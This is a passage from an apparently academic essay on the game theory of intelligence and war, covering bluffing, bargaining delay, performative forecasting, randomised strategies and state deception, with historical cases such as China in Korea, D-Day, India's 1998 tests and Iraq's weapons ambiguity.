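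Let x be B's estimate of the chance that A is informed. If B accepts the first offer, it gets 0.05. If it refuses, it gets 0.25(1 − x) + 0.05x − 0.05 on average, which simplifies to 0.20 − 0.20x. B does better by refusing whenever x is below 0.75.

| What A knows | B's estimate of the chance that A is informed | What an irresolute B does | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Above 75% | Accepts 0.05 at once | 0.95 | 0.05 |
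| Informed | Below 75% | Refuses, then accepts 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Uninformed | Above 75% | Accepts 0.05 at once | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Uninformed | Below 75% | Refuses, then accepts 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

B decides whether to bluff based on how likely it thinks A is to be informed, but the bluff works only if A is uninformed. If B thinks there is an even chance that A is informed, it bluffs even when A can recognize the bluff, and both sides then lose 0.05. An uninformed A that B believes to be informed does as well as if it were. Being believed to be informed raises an uninformed A's payoff by 0.25 but an informed A's by only 0.05, so an uninformed A has more reason to claim that it is informed.

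The example assumes that neither side can attack before the second offer and that both know what waiting costs. It also assumes that an uninformed A always believes a refusal, which is unrealistic because A should expect irresolute states to bluff. Suppose instead that each side anticipates the other's behaviour, and that A puts the chance that B is resolute at 40 percent. When x is below 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which an irresolute B bluffs half the time and an uninformed A raises its offer only some of the time. If A repeats its offer of 0.05 to a resolute B, they fight.

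An uninformed A then runs a 30 percent risk of war if B is certain that A is uninformed, and a 20 percent risk if B thinks there is an even chance that A is informed. If B puts that chance above 75 percent, the risk is zero. An irresolute B then no longer bluffs, so A can treat a refusal as proof of resolve. B's suspicion that A is informed can therefore prevent a war even if A is uninformed.

War can also become more likely when B knows that A can see its army. In the previous section's example of a new weapon and a defence against it, the number of combinations that led to war rose from five to seven out of nine when A could see B's army and B knew this. If A can see B's army but B does not know it, war occurs in only four. A stops attacking when B has the defence, and B, which does not know why A is holding back, stays at peace as before.

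A's average payoff in that example is 0.47 without the intelligence, 0.50 with it if B is unaware, and 0.46 if B knows. So A would be better off with no intelligence than with intelligence that B knows about. B's awareness prevents A's restraint from reassuring B in this example, whereas in the bluffing example it discourages B from posing as resolute.

### Why talks can drag on

Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, study a seller and a buyer bargaining over an item that is worth nothing to the seller and, say, either 100 or 40 to the buyer. The seller names a price in each round until the buyer accepts, and both prefer to trade sooner. The seller either knows that the buyer's value is 100 or is unsure of it, and the buyer does not know which is the case.

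If everyone knew the seller was informed, it would ask for 100 and the buyer would pay. If everyone knew the seller was unsure, the buyer would expect price cuts, and the price would quickly fall to 40. With very frequent offers, there would be almost no delay in either case. Feinberg and Skrzypacz prove that when the buyer cannot tell which seller it faces, there is some chance of a substantial delay, however frequent the offers are.

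Agreement cannot always come quickly when the buyer does not know whether the seller is informed. If it did, an informed seller would get almost 100 from a high-value buyer, and an uninformed seller could also get almost 100 by briefly copying the informed seller's prices. But the buyer could briefly refuse high prices, as a low-value buyer would, and then pay the uninformed seller only 40, for a gain of 60. The buyer and the uninformed seller would then expect a total of almost 160 from a trade that creates only 100, so they cannot both get what they expect.

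In the equilibrium that Feinberg and Skrzypacz construct, the informed seller slowly raises the price towards 100. The uninformed seller charges the same prices for a while, then drops to 40 at a random time. The high-value buyer also gives in at a random time, so the uninformed seller and this buyer may each hold out in the hope that the other will concede first.

Their theorem applies only to equilibria that meet two conditions. First, the buyer must not attribute a surprising move to a type of seller that could never gain from it. This lets an informed seller prove that it is informed by asking an absurd price, such as 200, for so long that an uninformed seller would rather have settled. Second, once the buyer is certain which type of seller it faces, the two must bargain as if that had been common knowledge from the start. Without such conditions, there are equilibria with no delay, such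 as one in which the buyer takes every unexpected demand as a sign that the seller is uninformed.

The delay disappears if no type of seller is ever completely certain. A seller who is 99 percent sure that the buyer's value is 100 will still cut its price after enough refusals, so an uninformed seller gains little by copying it. This sharp difference between 99 and 100 percent depends on very frequent offers, because a more confident seller may take more rounds to reach a low price. If governments need a week to approve each offer, a nearly certain A could also hold out for a long time.

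In a crisis, an irresolute B is like the high-value buyer because it would concede the most to get a settlement, and A's generous offer of 0.25 corresponds to the low price. Feinberg and Skrzypacz's buyer and seller cannot fight, so their result is a reason to expect standoffs rather than wars. A standoff can still lead to war, since a resolute B might prefer to attack than wait through months of unacceptable offers.

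The result also requires delay to be harmful, so it fits a blockade or a long mobilisation better than a quiet border dispute in which each side keeps what it holds. It is enough for B to think A might be certain, for instance because a copy of B's negotiating instructions is missing. A need not actually have certainty, which may seem too much to ask of an intelligence service.

Talks can stall even when both sides know all the payoffs. Friedenberg (2019), in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, finds that negotiators may hold back a good offer early for fear of making the other side more optimistic about what it can get later. A could still have this worry even if it knew exactly what B would accept.

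### When B learns about itself in secret

A may not know how much B knows about its own prospects in a war. Gibilisco and colleagues mention that Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, war is most likely when such learning takes moderate effort.

In the earlier example, B expects 0.2 from a war, but the true figure could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose the range comes from B's uncertainty about its own costs, and A expects 0.6 from a war whatever B's costs are.

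If finding out costs B less than about 0.006, B always does it. A then offers 0.25, and B fights 25 percent of the time. If finding out costs more than 0.025, B never does it, A offers 0.2, and there is no war. Between these costs, a higher cost makes B less likely to find out but makes war more likely. Just below 0.025, B finds out only two thirds of the time, but A's offer has fallen almost to 0.2 and half of the informed versions of B reject it, so the risk of war is 33 percent.

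Gibilisco and colleagues leave the effect of leaks to future research, but we can extend the example. Suppose A can see whether B has held a test but not what B learned from it. A would offer B 0.25 if B had held a test and 0.2 if it had not. B would be willing to pay up to about 0.056 for a test, partly because holding one would get it a better offer. If a test cost 0.04, B would not hold one in secret and there would be no war, but B would hold one that A could see, and the risk of war would be 25 percent.

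If A could also see the test results, it would offer B exactly what B then expected to get from a war. B would gain nothing by testing, and there would be no war. A satellite that photographs a missile launch without capturing the missile's flight data could therefore leave A worse off than having no satellite.

### Intelligence of unknown quality

The quality of A's intelligence can be a secret. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a weak state that may build a nuclear bomb and a strong state that may attack to stop it. The weak state can avoid an attack by admitting inspectors, but it would lose something by doing so, and only it knows how much. If it refuses, the strong state receives a report on whether there is a bomb. Only the strong state knows how reliable its reports are.

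If the weak state (B) expects the strong state (A) to have good intelligence, B is unlikely to build a bomb. A then never attacks after a report of no bomb. If A's intelligence is actually poor, A also ignores reports of a bomb, because they are probably false alarms. If B expects A's intelligence to be poor, B is likely to build. A then attacks after any report of a bomb and, if its intelligence really is poor, even after a report of no bomb. A may therefore attack when B has no bomb, despite having received a correct report.

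Suppose that A's reports are correct 90 percent of the time and that the payoffs are those from an example in which B cannot jam A's intelligence. After refusing inspection, B builds with a probability of about 27 percent if it expects A's accuracy to be between 80 and 100 percent, and about 76 percent if it expects it to be between 50 and 70 percent.

| B's estimate of how often A's reports are correct | Chance that B builds a bomb | Chance that A attacks | A's payoff | B's payoff |
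|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 27% | 31% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 50–70% | 76% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A's intelligence is equally good in both rows, but the risk of an attack more than doubles when B thinks it is poor, and both states end up worse off. These figures apply only after B refuses inspection. In the example, B would accept an inspection that reduced its payoff by up to 0.14 if it expected A's intelligence to be poor, but by no more than 0.01 if it expected A's intelligence to be good. A reputation for poor intelligence could therefore prevent some attacks by making B more likely to accept inspection.

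Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, assumed that both states know how accurate the intelligence is, and found that less accurate intelligence makes the strong state more willing to attack. According to Ma and Biran (2023), in *Attacking a nuclear facility*, better intelligence makes both states better off when its quality is common knowledge. When its quality is secret, better intelligence does not always help the weak state, and it may not help the strong one either.

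A wants B to believe that A's intelligence is good, even when it is poor. In the example, if A's reports were correct only 60 percent of the time, A's payoff would be 0.73 when B expected good intelligence and 0.35 when B expected poor intelligence. B therefore has no reason to believe A's unsupported claims about the quality of its intelligence.

### Showing the advantage or hiding it

A can discourage bluffs by proving that it is informed, but the proof may help B cut off the source. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) discusses this choice for military capabilities that work only while secret. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. It hid this ability because it feared the Soviets would respond, for example by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed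 years to recover part of what it lost.

In the bluffing example, an informed A gains 0.05 by convincing B that it is informed. In the earlier game with a single offer, knowing B's type was worth 0.06 to A on average. If proving that it is informed would lead B to close the source, A would lose more in the next similar crisis than it gained in this one. Hiding the source is therefore usually better if A expects to need it again. Showing it becomes more attractive if the source will soon be lost anyway, or if a bluff could lead to war rather than just delay.

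Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether it is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, so Green and Long think the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret.

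In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept these communications was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

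By these tests, A could safely show B a forecast based on public data and a commercial AI model, since others could reproduce it. A should be much more careful with a forecast based on an informant in B's cabinet.

A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were a real threat, but apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Similarly, A might correctly predict several of B's decisions in a sealed document and open it afterwards in front of B's diplomats. B would learn that A could predict its decisions, but not whether A had used a model, a microphone or a spy, though it might still search for all three.

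A's advantage is hard to hide once A starts to use it. If uninformed states usually raise their offers after a refusal, repeating an offer of 0.05 gives B evidence that A is informed. To protect its source, A may sometimes have to raise an offer it knows B would eventually accept, giving up 0.20 each time.

Secrecy can also keep information from A's own officials. Green and Long describe how the United States restricts some military programmes to so few people that even participants in classified war games may not learn what a capability does. A's negotiators could therefore bargain without information that another office has. A hidden advantage can be especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that cyber operations against nuclear command systems can lead to rational miscalculation. A government that did not know its command system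 was compromised might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Estimating an opponent's AI

B's estimate of what A knows may be especially unreliable if A's advantage comes from AI. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure and that this makes disagreement about the chances of victory more likely. He is writing about a possible war between AI systems and humanity, so his argument applies only in part to a war between two states.

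Some of his reasons do apply to B's problem. B cannot convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and people have little insight into how they reach their results. B might know that A's system had done well in a public forecasting tournament and still not know how well it could predict the decisions of B's cabinet.

Other reasons Goldstein gives do not carry over to two human governments. He expects humans and AI systems to analyse evidence in very different ways and to have different physical weaknesses. Two human governments would have more in common, especially if both used similar AI models. He also acknowledges that a war could be hard to predict in the same way for both sides, in which case they might still agree on the odds.

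Goldstein adds that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when capabilities are already so uncertain. This would help an uninformed A that boasted about its AI, but it could harm an informed A, because B might dismiss a true claim as a boast and bluff anyway.

B can reduce its uncertainty by testing a comparable model on itself. It could give the model its public statements, budgets and troop movements, and see how well the model predicts decisions its government has already made in secret. If the predictions are good, B should assume that A can do at least as well. If they are poor, A might still have a better model or have stolen B's cabinet minutes.

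## Forecasting an adversary that knows it is being forecast

If B works out what A expects it to do, B can do something else. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a scene from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, and his enemy, Professor Moriarty, is following him. The train stops once, at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can anticipate this and stop at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that more reasoning could not settle the matter and that one of them would have to make an arbitrary decision.

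Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can be self-defeating, meaning that people's reactions to it make it false (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money.

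### Forecasts that survive publication

Two papers from 1954 found that if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, some forecast remains true after everyone has heard it. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon showed it for election polls.

Suppose A publishes its estimate, F, of the chance that B will raid a border post this month. Without a published forecast, the chance is 60 percent. A higher published figure makes A's garrison more alert and a raid less attractive, so the true chance falls to 0.6 − 0.5F. If A publishes 60 percent, the true chance is 30 percent, and if it publishes 30 percent, the true chance is 45 percent. The forecast matches the true chance only if A publishes 40 percent.

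Mathematicians call a forecast a fixed point if it equals the true chance of the event once the adversary has responded to the forecast. At least one fixed point must exist if the true chance never jumps as A's forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent. The true chance can't be below the forecast at 0 or above it at 100, so the two must be equal at some point in that range.

A could find that value by publishing the true rate from the previous round as its next forecast, which gives 60, 30, 45 and 37.5 percent and eventually settles at 40. This does not work if B reacts more strongly. If the true chance is 0.9 − 1.25F (or zero where that is negative), the correct forecast is still 40 percent, but A's forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 90 percent.

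In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe the forecast. If B reacted only half as much as in the first example, publishing 40 percent would make the true chance 50 percent, and the correct forecast would be 48 percent. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

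There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose A mobilises whenever it puts the chance of war above 50 percent. Mobilising raises that chance from 10 to 90 percent, because B, fearing an attack, is then likely to strike first. A forecast of either 10 or 90 percent would be correct if A acted on it, so A needs some basis other than accuracy for choosing which to publish.

### Reactions that jump

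Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objects that real reactions to a forecast often change abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose 55 of 100 voters support a candidate, but 10 of those supporters will vote against him if a poll predicts that he will win. He gets 45 votes if the poll forecasts more than 50, and 55 if it forecasts 50 or fewer, so no forecast is right.

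Military decisions can change abruptly in the same way. Suppose A sends reserves to the border if it thinks an attack is more likely than not, and B attacks unless the reserves arrive. If A's forecast is above 50 percent, it sends the reserves and B does not attack. If the forecast is lower, the reserves stay away and B attacks. This happens even if A keeps its forecast secret, because B can see whether the reserves move. Scriven makes the same point about a driver who is refused insurance. The driver infers that the insurer expects him to crash, and he may prove the insurer wrong by driving more carefully.

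Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse a situation with the same structure, in which a forecast of many Covid cases leads governments to prevent them. They recommend forecasting what will happen under each possible response. In the border example, A's analysts could say that B will attack if the reserves stay away and will not attack if they move. Both statements remain true whatever A does. This works if the forecast affects B only through A's response, but not if B reacts to the forecast itself, for example because it wants to prove A wrong.

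Boeken and his co-authors also show that the usual scoring methods can reward false conditional forecasts. Suppose moving reserves would cut the risk of an attack from 100 to 50 percent. If an analyst honestly said so, A would move the reserves, and the analyst would then have to forecast an attack with even odds. If the analyst claimed instead that reserves would make no difference, A might leave them in barracks. B would then attack as predicted, and the analyst would get a perfect score. One remedy is to base part of the forecaster's reward on how well things turn out for A.

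Machine-learning researchers call a forecast "performative" when it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of loan applicants who change their finances to suit a bank's credit model until the model no longer works. B could similarly change its troop movements or budgets until a model that relies on them no longer predicts its behaviour.

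Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that are almost perfectly calibrated, even if reactions to them jump, but may have to choose them partly at random. In the example with reserves, A could switch at random between a forecast of 50 percent and one very slightly higher, and B would attack half the time, as forecast. The forecasts would be calibrated but no more informative to A than a coin toss.

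Perdomo adds that forecasters can do better by using their influence over events. If A gives up little by moving the reserves, it should always forecast an attack. Its forecasts would all be wrong because they would keep B from attacking.

### An opponent that wants the forecast to be wrong

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the other's choice always wins. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. Each then knows the odds of the other's choice but cannot use them to gain an advantage.

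Von Neumann and Morgenstern later solved the Holmes problem as a game of this kind with unequal stakes. Moriarty gains 100 if he catches Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes escapes through Dover. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes to Dover, the chase continues and neither gains. Holmes should then get off at Canterbury 60 percent of the time, and Moriarty should go to Dover 60 percent of the time. Moriarty catches him 48 percent of the time. (In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past.)

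Suppose that B can attack through one of two mountain passes and A can guard only one. The attack succeeds if A guards the wrong pass. A has a system whose predictions of which pass B's generals will choose are correct 90 percent of the time, but it cannot predict a coin toss.

| What B knows | How B chooses a pass | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| B does not suspect that A is predicting its choice | Its generals choose the one they prefer | 10% |
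| B suspects that A is predicting its choice | It tosses a coin | 50% |
| B sees the prediction | It takes the other pass | 100% |

The last row assumes A does not know about the leak. If A knew, it would stop relying on the prediction, and both sides would have to guess again.

Even mild suspicion that A has the system is enough to make a coin toss worthwhile for B. Suppose B values a successful attack at 1, and preparing to use either pass reduces its payoff by 0.05. Without a prediction, A guards the right pass half the time. If x is B's estimate of the chance that A has the system, letting the generals choose is worth 0.5 − 0.4x to B and tossing a coin is worth 0.45, so B should toss a coin if x is above one eighth. B's suspicion therefore removes most of A's advantage, but even without the system, A can lead B to make unnecessary preparations by claiming to have it.

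Scriven advises a forecaster with secret data to save it for a very large gain, because using it may reveal it. He also recommends that the other side give itself more options. In his Cold War example, the United States has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack on a city if it concentrates its missile defences there. If the Soviet Union chooses at random between New York and Los Angeles, the chance falls to 37.5 percent. If it adds three cities to the choice, the chance falls to 15 percent.

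### Whether such an opponent is unpredictable in principle

Scriven believed that a determined opponent could be unpredictable even without tossing a coin. Suppose B wants to prove A's prediction wrong, has all of A's information, and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that B would go north, B would realise this and go south. A therefore cannot use it to predict B's choice correctly, even if A keeps the prediction secret.

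Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven's argument relies on a hidden premise that A and B can both finish their calculations. To predict B, A has to work out what B will conclude about A's prediction. To evade A, B has to repeat A's calculation. If each needs more computing time than the other to finish, they cannot both finish. If A has more time, it makes a correct prediction before B can reproduce it, and if B has more, A has to guess. Every opponent could face a predictor powerful enough to predict it, and every predictor could face an opponent powerful enough to evade it, but neither fact makes anyone unpredictable in principle.

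This reply makes relative computing power important, which puts a weaker B at a disadvantage. B is also unlikely to meet Scriven's other condition, that it knows everything A knows about it. Scriven accepts that A may be able to predict B if B is wrong about what A knows. A coin toss protects B better than trying to outthink A, because it works even if B doesn't know what A knows.

Two states that face each other repeatedly may still fail to learn to predict each other, even if both are rational. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by Foster and Young, describes a version of matching pennies in which the prizes are snacks and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. A rational player will toss a coin only if both options seem exactly equally good. Given what a player has learned from earlier rounds, the chance of an exact tie is zero,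 so each player picks the side that seems better. If both players could predict each other's choice, the one about to lose would switch, so at least one must be predicting badly. Foster and Young prove that in some games this problem never goes away, whatever method the players use to learn and even if they plan ahead.

The players in the model learn only from each other's moves. A may also know how B values each option and how B forms its expectations, and could then work out B's next move. B would then have a good reason to choose at random, since A could exploit any deliberate choice. A could still learn how often B uses each pass, because average behaviour can be regular even when the next move is unpredictable.

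### What randomising protects

By choosing at random, B can hide where it will attack or where it has put its missiles. It is less obvious that randomizing can hide B's reservation point, r.

Suppose B can attack through either of two passes and A can guard only one. B would win 50 percent of the time through the unguarded pass but only 10 percent of the time through the guarded one. If A can predict B's choice 90 percent of the time, B's chance of victory is 14 percent and, with a war cost of 0.1, its reservation point is 0.04. If B chooses by tossing a coin, its chance of victory rises to 30 percent and its reservation point to 0.2. The coin toss raises the least B will accept by 0.16, which can get B a better settlement without fighting. But if A knows that B will toss a coin, A can still calculate the new reservation point and offer exactly 0.2.

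B could also try to get a better offer by threatening to let a coin toss decide whether it accepts a low one. Suppose war costs A 0.1 as well, so that A expects 0.6 from fighting, and B announces that it will toss a coin over any offer below 0.3. If A believed this, offering 0.2 would give it 0.8 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.7. Offering 0.3 would also give A 0.7, so the threat could raise B's share to almost 0.3.

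B would not want to carry out its threat to toss a coin. If A offered 0.21, B would do better to accept than to toss, because it expects only 0.2 from a war. B would be indifferent if the offer were exactly 0.2, but A can prevent this by offering slightly more. B would therefore have to bind itself to the coin toss in advance. If it could do that, it would do better to bind itself to refuse anything below about 0.4, the most A would concede.

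Randomising works for the mountain passes because B does not mind which one it uses, so long as A does not know. It would not work for the choice between accepting 0.21 and going to war, because B prefers one to the other. Bluffing would not help either, since it works only against an uninformed A. To hide its reservation point from an informed A, B would need decoys or false signals.

### The causes that neither side can see

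Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that private information makes individual wars almost impossible to predict. Strength that both states can see affects the terms of a settlement but does not explain why they failed to reach one. That failure comes from whatever the states could not see or allow for in their bargaining, which scholars usually cannot see beforehand either. In a statistical model of war, these causes end up in the error term, the part of the outcome that the model does not explain. Scholars may therefore be able to identify dangerous disputes without being able to predict which of them will lead to war.

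Gartzke's argument does not cover commitment problems, which can lead to wars that both states see coming.

When A was unsure of B's reservation point, better forecasting eventually reduced the risk of war to zero. B's coin toss creates new uncertainty, but this need not cause a war. If both states know that B will choose its pass at random, they can agree that B has a 30 percent chance of victory and settle on that basis.

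But secret forecasting can also make war more likely, because it reduces A's uncertainty about B's plan while leaving B unaware that its odds have fallen. Suppose war now costs each side only 0.05. B expects a 30 percent chance of victory and will accept no less than 0.25. If A shares that estimate, it will concede up to 0.35, so they can settle. Now suppose A has secretly bugged the room where B tosses its coin, and learns the right pass 90 percent of the time. A now puts B's chance of victory at 14 percent and will concede no more than 0.19. They fight because B still demands at least 0.25.

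If A told B about the bug, A would lose its source and get at most 0.75, less than the 0.81 it expects from fighting. Because of the bug, A knows where B will attack, but the two sides now disagree about who will win.

Successful forecasting can also make the remaining wars look less predictable. Suppose A faces 100 disputes, 40 of them with resolute rivals, and would make a stingy offer in all of them without better information, leading to 40 wars. With forecasts that identify each kind of rival correctly 90 percent of the time, A recognises 36 of the resolute rivals and makes them generous offers, which they accept. The other four receive stingy offers and fight. The forecasts predicted none of these four wars, because they misidentified those rivals as willing to accept. A historian who counted only correct predictions of war would give the forecasts no credit for the 36 wars they helped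 prevent.

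## Concealment and deception by the weaker state

In the example with two possible rivals, an irresolute B received 0.25 of the stake from an uninformed A, but only 0.05 once A could tell how little it would accept, so it has 0.20 to protect. B can toss a coin to hide where it will attack, but that doesn't hide the least it will accept. To hide that, B has to influence the evidence A collects.

A state can practice denial by removing true signals, for example by hiding tanks or sending orders by courier instead of radio. It can also practice deception by supplying false signals, such as dummy tanks or planted documents. Or it can remain ambiguous, perhaps by refusing inspections whether or not it has anything to hide, so that its rival cannot tell whether it does.

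Whether B needs concealment or deception depends on what A would do without new information. In the example, A makes the generous offer if it thinks the chance that B is resolute is above about 57 percent. If A's initial estimate is 70 percent, B only has to keep A's spies from learning more. But if the estimate is 40 percent, A will make the stingy offer if B only conceals information, so B has to give A a false sign of resolve.

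### Secret arms

States can also create new secrets. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in 2008 that two states that start with no private information have reason to keep each other uncertain about how heavily they arm, even though this creates a risk of war.

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple model of hidden arming. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the stake, and a state that has secretly armed beats an unarmed one 80 percent of the time. If both states are armed or both are unarmed, each is equally likely to win. Weapons cost 9 percent of the stake.

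If both states stayed unarmed and split the stake equally, either could do better by secretly arming and fighting, for an expected payoff of 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55. If both always armed, they would again split the stake equally, because a war would give each only 0.4. But either could then secretly skip the weapons, save 0.09 and still collect its half. Each state therefore has to be unpredictable. By the model's formulas, each arms half the time, and they fight when both have armed, so the risk of war is 25 percent. Each state averages 0.43, compared with 0.5 if they could prove to each other that they were unarmed.

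Meirowitz and colleagues also find that direct peace talks can make war more likely overall. The talks help armed states settle, which makes arming less risky, so more states arm. A mediator can avoid this effect.

If A could see every weapon B bought, it would not have to guess whether B was arming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) finds that peace prevails when military investment is perfectly transparent, but that when a state can arm undetected, its adversaries may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

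Some military information stays hidden even though nobody is concealing it. *The enemy votes*, an article on improvised weapons, describes how fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan developed such weapons from local materials and tested them in battle. No central file listed what the weapons could do, and fighting could take years to reveal it. Even if A had read all of B's government papers, it could miss such a capability.

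### Strong states that pretend to be weak

A strong state gets better terms if its rival knows it is strong, but if war comes anyway, it would rather the rival had underestimated it and failed to prepare. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models a state that must weigh these two aims against each other.

Suppose B makes a final demand and A, if it refuses, can spend 0.08 on extra mobilisation before they fight. War costs each side 0.05. A weak B wins 10 percent of the time against an unprepared A and 5 percent against a prepared one. For a strong B, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. A initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong.

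In one of Slantchev's equilibria, a strong B demands 0.53 three quarters of the time. This demand reveals its strength, and A refuses 89 percent of the time and mobilises. Otherwise, a strong B demands only 0.25, as a weak B would, and A refuses 40 percent of the time and does not mobilise. Each demand is worth 0.37 to a strong B on average, but when it demands 0.25 it hopes for a refusal, because war against an unprepared A is worth 0.55 to it.

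Slantchev finds that feints are less common when surprise does more damage, because A then mobilises on weaker suspicion and is harder to catch unprepared.

His main case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. In late November, the American command thought that the over 440,000 United Nations troops faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in North Korea. China had actually moved in more than 300,000 troops, who marched on mountain roads, hid by day, and stood still if an aircraft appeared. These troops defeated the offensive that UN forces launched on 24 November.

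Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, since an early, open show of force might have stopped the UN advance without a war against China. Slantchev argues that such a show would also have exposed the Chinese army to American air power if the advance had continued. Some historians think that China's leaders wanted to fight and so had nothing to gain from deterrence, but Slantchev rejects that view. American officials had treated the lack of visible preparations as evidence that China would stay out. In Trager's model of diplomacy, too, war can occur because resolved states decline to reveal their intentions.

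### Opponents that believe the lie

Cheap talk should not mislead A if A is fully rational. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) explains why states lie anyway by allowing that some opponents are not fully rational.

In the earlier example, B can attack through either of two passes and A can guard only one. B fakes radio traffic about the northern pass. If the chance c that A takes such signals at face value is 0.7, B attacks through the southern pass every time. If A is rational, it expects this and guards the south, but 70 percent of the time A believes the signals and guards the north, so B's attack succeeds.

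If c is 0.3, the same plan would succeed only 30 percent of the time, so B does better by tossing a coin. Its attack then succeeds half the time, even if A believes the signal. Crawford's model, in which some deceivers may also be less than fully rational, has some equilibria in which rational players exploit credulous ones and others in which the presence of rational players protects everyone.

Crawford begins with the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy in June 1944. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies*, the deception began in 1943 and used spies and decoys to suggest a later landing further north. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England, gave it dummy equipment and radio traffic, and had double agents report on it. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings.

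Calais was also the shortest crossing, so the deception reinforced what German commanders already found plausible. And the Allies had broken German codes, so they could check whether the Germans believed them. In this model, B cannot check what A believes, so it might build a dummy army and never find out that A recognised it on the first day.

### Hiding from satellites and aircraft

In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Indian desert. India called off the test after the American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence, which also revealed what the satellites could detect. When India carried out tests in May 1998, the United States had no warning. Indian engineers had done much of their work at night and put equipment back in its place by morning, and very few officials had known of the plan.

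A review for the CIA, led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah, found that analysts had also assumed that India's new government would think as Americans did. American officials had discounted the governing party's campaign promise to consider nuclear weapons. Better imagery would not have corrected the analysts' assumption. Because India kept its preparations secret, the United States could only impose sanctions after the tests, whereas in 1995 it had threatened them beforehand.

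During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, the Serbian army hid its vehicles and set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. NATO assessed that September that it had hit 93 tanks. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that American investigators on the ground had confirmed only 14. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Serbs could have removed wrecks before investigators arrived, but NATO clearly had trouble counting what it had destroyed.

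Serbia nevertheless accepted NATO's main terms after 78 days. The decoys protected its army, but NATO was also bombing bridges, factories and power stations in Serbia itself, and Russia had stopped supporting Serbia's refusal. A state that conceals its forces can still have a low reservation point if its other losses are large enough.

### Iraq's doubtful weapons

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but no longer had them by the end of the decade. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) cite research reporting that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle the weapons were gone, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Analysts have called this policy "deterrence by doubt".

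In their model, B can refuse inspections, and A does not know whether B has advanced weapons or whether B is reckless and might share them with terrorists. Suppose A would gain 0.1 by attacking an unarmed B but lose 0.3 if B had the weapons and used them in the war. A would lose 0.05 by leaving an armed B alone if B is cautious, and 0.6 if B is reckless.

If A knew that B was unarmed, it would attack. If A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B is armed, that doubt can either deter or provoke an attack, depending on how likely A thinks it is that B is reckless. A holds back if it puts the chance that B is reckless below about 27 percent, and attacks if it puts it higher.

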